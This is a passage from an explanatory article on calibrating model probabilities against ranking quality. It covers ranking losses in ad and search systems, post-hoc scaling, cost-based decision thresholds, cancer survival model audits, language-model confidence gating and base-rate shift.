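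The tabular experiments covered 196 datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples and three models: boosted trees (XGBoost), a plain neural network and a more elaborate one called RealMLP. The new rule was used to choose both the hyperparameters and the epoch. It lowered log loss on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, and often improved accuracy and AUC. Results on smaller datasets were noisy, probably because the same small validation set was used to choose the model and the epoch and to fit the temperature. The advantage became clear at about 10,000 examples, with 1,600 of them used for validation.

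Refinement sometimes deteriorates before calibration. Berta and colleagues also analysed logistic regression with many inputs, varying the strength of the penalty on large weights instead of the number of epochs. When most inputs were about equally informative, calibration error reached its minimum at a stronger penalty than refinement error, which corresponds to stopping earlier. When a few informative inputs were mixed with many poor ones, the order reversed. Choosing the penalty by refinement error lowered the final loss by 2% in their main example and by up to 25% in extreme cases.

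Fine-tuning a language model often involves several passes over a small dataset, so the same problem can arise. Berta and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that report it, one by Wang, Shi and colleagues and the other by Xiao, Hou and colleagues. They also cite a 2024 study by Ranjan, Garg and colleagues, who used the loss measured after such post-hoc corrections to choose the epoch at which to stop training, and got better instruction-tuned models.

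In the two 2026 studies of language models described earlier, training doesn't seem to have traded good probabilities for better answers, since the answers could get worse too. A fitted temperature could correct such a model's confidence, but it couldn't restore the better answers from an earlier epoch.

### Losses that depend only on differences

Search engines and advertising systems often train with losses aimed directly at the order. A pairwise loss, such as RankNet's, takes a positive example i and a negative example j with scores sᵢ and sⱼ and charges

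−log σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

A listwise loss, such as ListNet's, applies a softmax to all the scores in a list and takes −log of the positive example's share. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change this loss, so the level of the scores is arbitrary and a score of 2 no longer corresponds to a probability of 0.88. Training usually compares only items shown together, so each list can have its own arbitrary level. The same score might correspond to a click rate of 1% in one search and 30% in another.

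Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Self-boosted Framework for Calibrated Ranking*, go further and offer a proof that the pairwise loss and log loss can't share a best solution. The proof seems to be mistaken. Take two videos that a user clicks independently, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. The user clicks only the first with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and only the second with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The rest of the time they click both or neither, and the pair adds nothing to the loss. The expected loss is therefore lowest when

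σ(s₁ − s₂) = 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08) = 0.69

which makes the difference between the scores 0.81. The true logits are −1.39 and −2.20, and they also differ by 0.81. The proof overlooks the tied pairs and sets σ(s₁ − s₂) to 0.18, which would rank the more popular video below the other.

The true logits thus minimize both log loss and the pairwise loss, though adding the same constant to every logit leaves the pairwise loss unchanged. The listwise softmax differs slightly from log loss because its best scores are log p plus a constant, instead of log(p/(1 − p)) plus a constant. For click probabilities below 10%, log p and log(p/(1 − p)) differ by less than 0.11, and they always give the same order.

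### Rank first, calibrate afterwards

If a model's scores put examples in the right order but aren't accurate probabilities, one can train the model for ranking and calibrate the scores afterward. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) proposed doing this for linear models by minimizing a pairwise loss and then applying isotonic regression. The paper points out that a ranking with the highest possible AUC must be a strictly increasing function of the true probability, so calibrating it recovers the true probability.

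In their experiments, the ranking loss accounted for only a small part of the improvement. On GCAT, a text collection with only positive and unlabelled training examples, logistic regression had a squared error of 0.0579. Isotonic regression lowered that to 0.0423, and switching to the ranking loss lowered it further to 0.0419. On hospital records, the new method had a slightly higher AUC than plain logistic regression (0.708 against 0.707) but also a slightly higher squared error (0.0460 against 0.0458). On a charity mailing, it earned $13,671, compared with $13,338 for logistic regression, but this result comes from a single test set.

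Menon and colleagues assume that the model can represent the best ranking. If it can't, better ranking and better probabilities may compete. Suppose 800 examples have a true probability of 0, 150 have 0.2 and 50 have 0.9, and a simple model can only divide them into two groups. If it separates the 800 from the rest, AUC is 0.93 and the Brier score after perfect calibration is 0.047. If it separates the 50 from the rest, AUC falls to 0.80, but the Brier score improves to 0.034. Both versions can be perfectly calibrated, but each loses a different kind of discrimination, which later calibration can't restore.

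For large networks, training for better ranking seems to do little harm to the probabilities after Platt scaling. Zhang and colleagues trained several versions of the video search model at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, on 1.9 billion examples from five days and tested them on the sixth. They measured ranking by group AUC, the AUC within each list averaged over lists. Training with ListNet instead of log loss raised group AUC from 0.6076 to 0.6107 but gave useless probabilities, with an ECE of 0.60. Platt scaling reduced ECE to 0.007 without changing group AUC.

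The log loss after Platt scaling was 0.5627, still slightly above the 0.5612 of the model trained on log loss. So the probabilities were a little worse, even though the ranking within lists was better. The difference may arise because one sigmoid for all searches can't correct scores whose overall level varies from one search to the next.

### Training on both losses

Advertising models are more commonly trained on the sum of the two losses. In *Joint Optimization of Ranking and Calibration with Contextualized Hybrid Model*, Sheng, Gao and colleagues (2023) argue that a plain sum gives a single logit two conflicting meanings. Their method, JRC, has two outputs for each ad, one for "click" and one for "no click", and the click probability is the sigmoid of their difference. Adding the same number to both outputs changes how they compare with other ads' outputs but leaves the probability unchanged,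 so the ranking loss has something to adjust that doesn't affect the probability.

They tested JRC on public data from the advertising company Avazu and on Alibaba's own advertising logs:

| Training loss | Avazu, AUC | Avazu, ECE | Alibaba, group AUC | Alibaba, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.7620 | 0.0042 | 0.6642 | 0.0021 |
| Pairwise | 0.7639 | 0.2784 | 0.6710 | 0.4517 |
| Listwise | 0.7646 | 0.5309 | 0.6714 | 0.4884 |
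| Log loss plus pairwise | 0.7644 | 0.0068 | 0.6673 | 0.0024 |
| JRC | 0.7649 | 0.0065 | 0.6705 | 0.0018 |

Adding log loss to a ranking loss restores most of the calibration. On Alibaba's data, JRC, which combines the two losses, ranked better and was better calibrated than a model trained on log loss alone. On Avazu, JRC ranked better and had a lower log loss (0.3667 against 0.3683), but its ECE was higher. In an online test, JRC raised Alibaba's click-through rate by 4.4% and revenue per thousand impressions by 2.4%.

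The comparison omits the simplest alternative, training with a pure ranking loss and then applying Platt scaling. The listwise model had the highest group AUC on Alibaba's data, and Platt scaling with an increasing sigmoid would have left that AUC unchanged. Without this baseline, we can't tell whether joint training gives better probabilities than calibrating afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues did include it, and their own method handles ranking and calibration in separate parts. The first part is a ranking model trained on log loss plus a pairwise loss. A pairwise loss normally requires all the items in a list to be in the same training batch, which prevents thorough shuffling of the data. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by storing the live system's scores for the whole list, so that each example can be compared with its neighbours' stored scores. The second part is a calibration curve that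 never decreases and is made of 100 straight pieces. A small network sets the curve's shape from the user and the search, and training this network doesn't affect the ranking model.

The ranking model alone had a group AUC of 0.6118, a log loss of 0.5614 and an ECE of 0.0056. Platt scaling lowered log loss to 0.5613 and ECE to 0.0051, and the learned curve lowered them to 0.5610 and 0.0045. With the curve, the method was slightly better on all three measures than training on log loss alone. The curve mattered much more when the ranking loss had a hundred times the weight of log loss, because ECE rose to 0.18 without it.

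In online testing, the full method raised click-through by 4.8% over the model trained on log loss, compared with 1.0% for the strongest joint loss tested. The calibration curve can't reorder the videos within a search, so most of the 4.8% increase probably came from the ranking model.

### A separate level for every list

*MLPlatt* (Bajger, Dusek and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with the arbitrary level of each list. It calibrates a search model from Allegro, a Polish online marketplace, after the model has been trained with a ranking loss. A small neural network receives the model's score and information about the search, such as the phrase and the user's device, but nothing else about the individual product. All scores in a listing therefore go through the same curve, which keeps the products in the same order as long as it rises.

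A penalty on negative slopes makes the curve more likely to rise. Without the penalty, calibration noticeably changed the order in 2.2% of 100,000 listings, and with a penalty weight of 1 this share fell to 0.00%. The penalty is weaker than the guarantee from a positive slope in Platt scaling, because a network's curve can still slope downward on searches unlike those in its training data.

On Allegro's data, the average ECE per device was 0.028 with ordinary Platt scaling and 0.002 with MLPlatt. The two methods ranked equally well within listings, but AUC over all listings was higher with MLPlatt, at 0.635 instead of 0.567, as one would expect if the ranking loss had left the scores in each listing at a different level. The differences were much smaller on public data from AliExpress, where the inputs did not include a search phrase. There, MLPlatt had an ECE per country of 0.003 and an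 AUC of 0.648, compared with 0.006 and 0.647 for Platt scaling.

Bajger and colleagues also compared MLPlatt with models trained on a joint loss, which had an ECE of about 0.04 but a higher AUC than MLPlatt, up to 0.650. However, they didn't calibrate these models after training, so the test compares a calibrated model with uncalibrated ones. All their results are offline.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems*, ensure that the curve always rises by training a network to output only positive slopes, which they add up to get the curve. The network also receives features of the individual item, so the curve preserves order only between examples with identical features. On Avazu, Platt scaling lowered ECE from 0.041 to 0.011 and left AUC at 0.741. The learned curve lowered ECE to 0.003 and raised AUC to 0.752.

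That rise in AUC comes partly from a second round of learning. The data were split by date, and the curve was fitted using all the features on more recent examples than the original model had seen. The version without features is a fairer test of the curve's shape alone, and its ECE was 0.008, about the same as that of isotonic regression.

Bai and colleagues then ran a week-long test on Kuaishou's video search. Compared with a smoothed isotonic regression, their method raised total watch time by 0.41% and click-through by 0.17%. Kuaishou combines several predicted scores into one before ranking videos, so changing the probabilities can change the final order.

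### Losses meant to improve calibration

Other losses instead try to prevent overconfidence during training. Label smoothing moves the targets away from 0 and 1. With C classes, each target y becomes (1 − λ)y + λ/C, and *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) gives a typical range for λ of 0.01 to 0.1. For a yes-or-no label and λ = 0.1, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05, so pushing probabilities beyond them does not lower the loss.

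Focal loss reduces the weight of examples that the network already gets right. If p is the probability given to the true class, the loss is

−(1 − p)^γ log p

With γ = 3, the focal loss on an example whose correct class is given probability 0.9 is a thousandth of the log loss. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) reported that focal loss gave better calibration than log loss, label smoothing or the Brier score across several datasets and architectures.

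Neither label smoothing nor focal loss is a proper loss. If a yes-or-no label has a true probability of 0.9, the expected loss is lowest at an output of 0.86 with label smoothing and about 0.65 with focal loss. Both pull probabilities towards 0.5, which offsets the overconfidence that comes from overfitting. Fitting a temperature after training has much the same effect, and it can match the size of the correction to each network.

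Unsurprisingly, the advantage often disappears after calibration. Berta and colleagues summarize a 2021 paper by Deng-Bao Wang, Lei Feng and Min-Ling Zhang as showing that changing the training loss can improve calibration before post-hoc calibration but not after it. If a network will get a fitted temperature anyway, a different loss is worth using only if it lowers refinement error. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) therefore trains networks on a stand-in for refinement error together with a form of label smoothing.

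These methods don't reliably improve calibration, even before any later correction. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) found that a version of focal loss, with γ set to 5 for low probabilities and 3 for the rest, did little to improve calibration on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. In *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025), two training-time methods lowered the ECE of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 3.7% to 1.4% and 3.6%, but raised that of a Vision Transformer from 5.6% to 6.3% and 10.8%. The paper's own post-hoc method lowered the ECE of both networks to about 0.5%.

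A calibration loss is more attractive when labelled data are scarce, because it needs no separate calibration set. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) makes this case for medical scans, where a network labels every pixel and each annotated scan is expensive. Its calibration loss gave calibration comparable to that of temperature scaling, which left segmentation quality unchanged. The paper still recommends temperature scaling when simplicity matters and there are enough scans to set some aside.

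## When does a deployed model need ranking, and when probabilities?

Whether a deployed model needs calibrated probabilities depends on how people use its scores. A clinic with time to phone 200 patients needs only a ranking, because it phones the 200 with the highest scores. Platt scaling with an increasing sigmoid can't change which patients those are.

A deployed model needs calibrated probabilities, not just a correct ranking, when someone weighs its scores against something else, such as the cost of a treatment or a score from another model. It also needs them when the scores are used to tell patients their risk. One prostate cancer model, for example, gave a risk of 7% where the observed risk was 70%.

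The hiring platform in *Learning about Markets from Models* has uses for both rankings and probabilities. A firm that fills a fixed number of jobs only needs to know which applicants rank highest. To send an applicant to a better-suited firm, the platform has to compare probabilities from different models, so the study used a separate slope and intercept for each of its three firms. It then ran all three models on 172,242 applications. For applicants in the top fifth on the platform's personality test, the predicted chance of staying 90 days was on average 26.9 percentage points higher at the best firm than at the firm they had applied to. For the bottom fifth, the difference was 16.4 points.

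Some of this gain arises because one firm keeps more of its workers, regardless of who they are. The study removed that part by adding a constant to each model's log-odds so that all three had the same average prediction, and the gains shrank by 7 and 2.2 points. The remaining gains are probably still too large, because the highest of three noisy predictions tends to be an overestimate, and nobody observed how long the same person would stay at two firms.

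### The cost of a wrong decision

Let c_FP be the cost of acting on a negative example and c_FN the cost of failing to act on a positive one. If an example is positive with probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_FP and not acting has an expected cost of p·c_FN. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − p)c_FP < p·c_FN, or p > c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN)

In medicine, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) traces this kind of cost-based reasoning back to Pauker and Kassirer. The formula compares the predicted probability p with a threshold that depends only on the costs, so a good ranking doesn't help if p is on the wrong side of the threshold.

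Suppose that acting wrongly costs 7 and failing to act costs 3, so the cut-off is 0.7. For the 1,000 examples used earlier, the costs for each group of 200 are:

| Logit | Raw probability | Fitted probability | Cost of acting | Cost of not acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.076 | 1,295 | 45 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.182 | 1,148 | 108 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.378 | 868 | 228 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.622 | 532 | 372 |
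| 4 | 0.982 | 0.818 | 252 | 492 |

With the raw probabilities, we act on the top two groups. Acting on the group at a logit of 2 is a mistake, because it costs 532, while leaving the group alone would cost 372. With the fitted probabilities, we act only on the top group, which lowers the total cost from 1,165 to 1,005.

How much calibration helps depends on the cut-off. If we swap the two costs, the cut-off becomes 0.3 and both sets of probabilities lead to the same decisions. Miscalibrated probabilities cause a wrong decision only when the cut-off lies between a group's predicted probability and its true frequency.

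Costs can also differ from case to case. Suppose a fraud team has time to check one of two card payments: $2,000 with a logit of −4, or $150 with a logit of 2. The raw probabilities give expected losses of $36 and $132, so the team checks the smaller payment. The observed frequencies give expected losses of $150 and $93, so it should have checked the larger one. The same error can occur when an advertising system multiplies a click probability by a bid.

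### Tuning the cut-off instead

Developers can often tune the cut-off on labelled data instead of calibrating the model. Raising the cut-off on the raw probabilities from 0.7 to 0.9 would also reduce the cost to 1,005. If a system makes one kind of decision with fixed costs, a tuned cut-off does everything Platt scaling could do, and doesn't assume that the errors follow a sigmoid.

However, a tuned cut-off suits only the costs it was tuned for. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) notes that moving the cut-off lets a single trained model serve many different costs. The formula gives each new cut-off directly if the probabilities are calibrated; otherwise, each new pair of costs requires another search through labelled data. Tuning is even less practical when every patient has different costs, for example because a drug's side effects depend on age.

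Some measures need a tuned cut-off even when the probabilities are right. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) tested whether expected calibration error (ECE) predicts the gain in F1 from tuning the cut-off. Over 540 runs, the correlation between ECE and the gain was slightly negative, at −0.09 or −0.06 depending on the bins used to compute ECE. The neural network had the largest average ECE (0.086, against 0.012 to 0.027 for the other models), but its F1 improved the least.

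F1 has its own best cut-off, which need not be 0.5. F1 equals twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of predicted positives and actual positives. Labelling n more examples positive, when a share f of them really are, adds 2fn to the numerator and n to the denominator, so F1 rises only if f is more than half the current F1. The best F1 on the 1,000 examples is 0.717, so the best cut-off is half that, about 0.36. F1 fell slightly after Platt scaling because the cut-off stayed at 0.5. A perfectly calibrated model for a rare label may need a cut-off far below 0.5, and tuning the cut-off will then raise its F1 a lot.

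### A third option: asking a person

Many systems can also send a case to a person. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticizes ordinary cost-based classification for omitting this option. Adding it creates two cut-offs, which *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives for heart failure prediction. In its example, a review costs 1, a false alarm 5 and a missed case 20. If p is the predicted probability of heart failure, an automatic "no" has a lower expected cost than a review when 20p < 1, or p < 0.05. An automatic "yes" has a lower expected cost than a review when 5(1 − p) < 1, or p > 0.8. Patients between the two cut-offs go to a doctor. The derivation assumes that the probabilities are calibrated and that the doctor is always right.

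On the 1,000 examples, the raw probabilities lead to the wrong decision for two groups. The group at a logit of −4 gets an automatic "no", though 7.5% are positive, and the group at a logit of 2 gets an automatic "yes", though 38% are negative. The total cost is 1,260. With the fitted probabilities, both groups go to review and the total cost falls to 980. Reviewing every example without a model would cost 1,000, which is less than using the raw probabilities.

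### An audit of cancer survival models

Doctors may use a predicted chance of survival to advise a patient or choose a treatment, so the probability has to be accurate. Ghawami (2026), in *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities*, tested neural networks that predict survival from microscope images of a tumour and genetic data. Researchers usually judge these models by the concordance index, which is related to AUC. Among pairs of patients where we know who died first, it measures how often the model gave that patient the higher risk.

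Ghawami trained three such models on data from 1,004 breast cancer patients, split into five parts, or folds, each held out in turn. The calibration test sorts a fold's patients into groups by predicted survival at about three and a half years, then compares predicted and observed deaths in each group. A fold fails if the differences are too large to put down to chance. Ghawami then fitted Platt scaling on the other folds' held-out predictions and repeated the test. The integrated Brier score in the table averages the squared error over time:

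| Model | Concordance index | Folds failed, raw | Folds failed, Platt | Integrated Brier score, raw | Integrated Brier score, Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurvPath | 0.669 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.223 | 0.216 |
| MCAT | 0.645 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.311 | 0.219 |
| MMP | 0.598 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.120 | 0.127 |

The concordance index stayed the same for all three. After isotonic regression, fitted on about 360 patients, every model failed in four of five folds, presumably because the regression overfitted.

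These tests are weak evidence about any single fold. Only about 30 patients died in each one, and Ghawami found that with so few deaths, a perfectly calibrated model fails the test 17% to 21% of the time instead of the intended 5%. We should therefore expect a calibrated model to fail in about one fold out of five. SurvPath's result after Platt scaling is consistent with that, but five failures out of five clearly are not. Passing doesn't prove much either, since the test can miss a moderate error in a small fold.

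The ranking in these experiments was only moderate. Ghawami's most striking example is MCAT on glioma, a brain cancer, where the concordance index was 0.817 and all five folds failed. It belongs to a second experiment with 11 models and five cancers, and nobody tried Platt scaling there. These models supplied only a risk score r for each patient, so Ghawami had to reconstruct the survival curves. The formula was

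S(t) = S₀(t)^exp(r − median r)

where S₀ is the average survival curve of the training patients. It assumes that one extra point of risk score multiplies the death rate by 2.7. If a model's scores are on some other scale, the reconstructed probabilities will be too extreme or too timid even if the ranking is perfect, and the fault lies partly with the formula. Ghawami's account of the methods applies the same reconstruction to MCAT and MMP on breast cancer, though the discussion treats those curves as the models' own output. SurvPath is the cleanest case.

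Across both experiments, 166 of 290 calibration tests failed after correction for multiple testing. No model had both a concordance index above 0.65 and at most one failed fold. Ghawami interprets this as a trade-off between ranking and calibration. Some of the pattern may instead arise because a model that barely distinguishes between patients comes close to predicting the average risk for everyone, which is a calibrated forecast.

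### Language models that answer or hand over

A company that uses a language model to answer questions might send some answers out directly and have a person check the rest. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared several scores for deciding which answers to check. Their own score comes from a linear classifier that uses the language model's internal state after it has answered to predict whether the answer is right. They tested it on 10,705 questions, using a small language model with two billion parameters that answered 81% of them correctly.

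For each score, they looked for the lowest cut-off at which 95% of the accepted answers were correct, and measured how many answers that let through:

| Score | AUC | ECE before Platt scaling | Share automated at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.88 | 0.22 | 62.1% |
| Average probability of the answer's words | 0.80 | 0.11 | 15.4% |
| Separate model built for yes-or-no decisions | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.2% |
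| Same model asked to grade the answer | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.0% |

The linear classifier's score was the worst calibrated in the table but by far the most useful. Platt scaling reduced its ECE to 0.006 and that of every other score to at most 0.020, so the other scores lost their advantage in ECE. The linear classifier's Brier score fell from 0.16, no better than a constant forecast, to 0.09. Platt scaling doesn't change the last column, because a cut-off chosen on labelled answers depends only on how the score orders them. It would matter to a company that set the cut-off from its costs or showed customers the probability.

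The classifier's raw probabilities were too low because of how Alves and Vermeersch weighted the training data. Correct answers outnumbered wrong ones by three to one, so they reduced the weight of correct answers to a third, which lowers every logit by log 3, or about 1.1. Both researchers work for Egen AI, the consultancy that funded the study. The results come from one language model, and about 98% of the questions come from one dataset.

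### Forecasts of scientific results and world events

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked language models for the probability that a biological hypothesis is true, given results from related experiments. Half of the 6,000 test hypotheses were true. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked them fairly well, with AUCs of 0.74 and 0.75. But anyone who needed probabilities would have done no worse by always using 0.5, which would have had a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), compared with 0.288 and 0.277 for the models.

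Calibration error makes up about 0.08 of each Brier score, and without it the scores would be around 0.20. Igoe and colleagues also trained three versions of a smaller open model on the task, which scored 0.177, 0.193 and 0.207. Perfect recalibration in each of the three fields of biology would therefore have put the untrained models level with two of the trained versions. The best trained version also ranked better, with an AUC of 0.82, and applying a sigmoid to the untrained models' outputs could not have produced that improvement.

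Igoe and colleagues report that Platt scaling came close to the trained model's calibration without changing the ranking. They object that it needs labelled examples and so can't replace training. But their training used 96,000 labelled examples, while fitting Platt scaling's slope and intercept takes perhaps a few hundred.

A scientist can also use the probabilities directly to pick the next experiment, by calculating which result would be most informative. On this task, the trained model gained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best untrained model. Better ranking and a different selection method probably contributed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to calibration.

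All this depends on fitting the sigmoid. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) instead took the slope from an earlier study. That study had found that language models give forecasts too close to 0.5, and it multiplied their logits by √3 (about 1.73), with no intercept. This turns a forecast of 0.7 into 0.81 and one of 0.9 into 0.98. Applying it to GPT-5.1's forecasts on 1,587 questions about economics, politics, sport and other topics worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

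Yuan and colleagues call their method Platt scaling, but they borrow its parameters from an earlier study instead of fitting them to the data. If a forecaster hedges less than the one in that study, the same slope makes it overconfident. A fitted slope could have been close to 1, or below it. They had plenty of resolved questions to fit one on, since they trained a model on them, so their result is evidence against borrowed parameters, not against Platt scaling.

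The borrowed slope also made related forecasts less consistent with each other. If a model gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite, the two add up to 1.2 before the correction and 1.34 after it. In the tests, the squared error of such sums rose by 61%.

### Do people act on better probabilities?

When a person makes the final decision, better probabilities help only if they change what that person does. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with American online workers. In one, 150 people each saw 20 rain forecasts and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers and saw the predicted chance that each borrower would repay. After every decision they learned the outcome and rated their trust in the model.

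The forecasts came from neural networks, and different groups saw different versions. Nizri and colleagues calibrated with isotonic regression, which had the lowest ECE in their tests. On the rain data, isotonic regression cut ECE from 0.089 to 0.008, while Platt scaling cut it to 0.038. Calibration made no clear difference to trust and hardly changed how closely people's decisions followed the forecasts.

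Over 20 forecasts, chance alone moves an observed frequency by about ten percentage points, so perhaps nobody could have noticed from experience that a model's probabilities were off by nine points.

A further correction did change people's decisions. According to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. To compensate, Nizri and colleagues exaggerated the calibrated probabilities, using a formula that turns 80% into 94% and 20% into 13%. In both experiments, decisions then followed the forecasts more closely than with calibration alone.

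The study measured the correlation between forecasts and decisions. More extreme forecasts can raise that correlation just by being further apart, so the result doesn't show that people decided better. Displaying 94% for an event that happens 80% of the time also misleads anyone who takes the number literally and gives the wrong probability to any software that reads it.

### When the base rate changes

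A fitted sigmoid goes out of date when new data stops resembling the data it was fitted on. The simplest change is in the base rate, as when a disease becomes rarer but the score distributions for people with and without it stay the same. Only the intercept then needs correcting, by the difference between the log-odds of the two base rates. The same correction applies to the bird species that calls more often at one wetland than in the training clips.

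Suppose the base rate for the 1,000 examples falls from 41.5% to 10%. The shift is

log(0.1/0.9) − log(0.415/0.585) = −2.20 + 0.34 = −1.85

so the intercept goes from −0.5 to −2.35:

| Logit | Old fitted probability | New true frequency | Probability with the new intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.076 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| −2 | 0.182 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
| 0 | 0.378 | 0.088 | 0.087 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.204 | 0.205 |
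| 4 | 0.818 | 0.416 | 0.412 |

A forecast of 0.62 falls to about 0.2. AUC stays at 0.818, so a team that monitors only AUC would see nothing wrong, even though the old probabilities are now 22 percentage points too high on average. With costs of 7 and 3, we would still act on the top group if we used the old sigmoid. For every 100 examples in that group, acting now costs about 58 × 7 = 406, and not acting costs about 42 × 3 = 126.

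Correcting the intercept takes much less data than training a new model. If a health agency publishes the new base rate, the correction needs no labels. Otherwise, a labeled random sample is enough. With 200 labels, about 20 of them positive, the standard error of the shift is about 0.24, which is small compared with a shift of 1.85.

### When more than the base rate changes

Alves and Vermeersch tried their classifier on six new sets of questions, where the language model answered only 65% correctly instead of 81%. With the cut-off left at 0.5, the share of accepted answers that were right fell from 95% to 88%. They say their data can't separate the effect of the model's lower accuracy from other changes, but the original figures allow a rough estimate. Those figures imply that the classifier accepted 76% of right answers and about 17% of wrong ones. If those shares had stayed the same,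 89% of accepted answers would have been right on the new questions, so the model's lower accuracy can explain most of the drop.

It can't explain why the classifier now accepted only 63% of the right answers, or why AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Even with a new cut-off chosen on the new questions, only 21% of answers could be released at 95% accuracy, compared with 62% before. Refitting the intercept, or the entire sigmoid, wouldn't raise that share.

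Calibration can also break when no individual's risk has changed. In the earlier example, half the examples at a logit of 2 had a true probability of 0.9 and half had 0.34, for an average of 0.62. If the first kind comes to make up 80% of the examples with that score, the average rises to 0.79. The network gives both kinds the same score, so the right probability for that score depends on their proportions. When the mix changes by different amounts at different scores, the slope has to change too, and the curve may no longer be a sigmoid.

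In the worst case, the ranking fails completely. On the hiring platform, each firm's model had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.91 on that firm's workers, but between 0.47 and 0.51 on the other firms' workers, which is no better than guessing. A sigmoid refitted at the new firm would have a slope close to zero, so it would give every worker nearly the same probability. These models were random forests, but the problem is not specific to trees.

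Igoe and colleagues found a milder version of this in their trained model. When they left one field of biology out of training and tested on it, the model kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration error but almost none of the improvement in discrimination. They conclude that calibration transfers between fields and ranking doesn't. But their test didn't include a change in base rate, because half of the hypotheses in all three fields were true by design. The base rate did change for the bird-sound networks, and a sigmoid fitted on one set of recordings often failed on another.

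### When to refit, and what to report

How often to refit depends on how quickly labels arrive. With five positives a week, the standard error of a weekly refit's intercept is at least 1/√5, or 0.45, so refitting weekly would add more error than a slow drift does. Using twenty weeks of data reduces the standard error to about 0.1 but averages over any change during that period. A reasonable compromise is to update the intercept often and refit the slope only when there are enough positives to show that it has changed.

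Outcomes can also take a long time to arrive. The hiring platform has to wait 90 days to learn whether someone stayed, and a five-year survival forecast takes five years to check, so a new sigmoid can only be fitted to cases at least that old.

Automation makes the problem worse. If people check only the answers below the cut-off, the answers above it get no new labels, and a refitted sigmoid has to extrapolate to that end of the scale. Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people also review a share of the high-confidence answers, both to detect drift and to supply data for retraining. They say that calibration may need monitoring and refitting too, but don't propose an interval.

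In medicine, reporting guidance covers more than ranking. Under the 2024 TRIPOD+AI checklist, researchers who develop or test clinical prediction models should state how they measured performance, with discrimination and calibration given as examples. According to Ghawami, the US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices includes calibration and uncertainty among the considerations for evaluating higher-risk products. Ghawami describes a wide gap between what regulators expect and what researchers report, though "expect" may be too strong for one consideration in a draft. The gap in reporting is real. Ghawami cites a survey of survival studies from 2023 to 2025 in which concordance measures appeared ten times as often as calibration measures, and a review of 48 studies combining tissue images with genetic data, none of which formally tested calibration.

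A team that publishes a calibrated model should also give the base rate of its calibration set. For example, a hospital where a disease is rarer than in the calibration set needs that rate to work out how far to shift the intercept.
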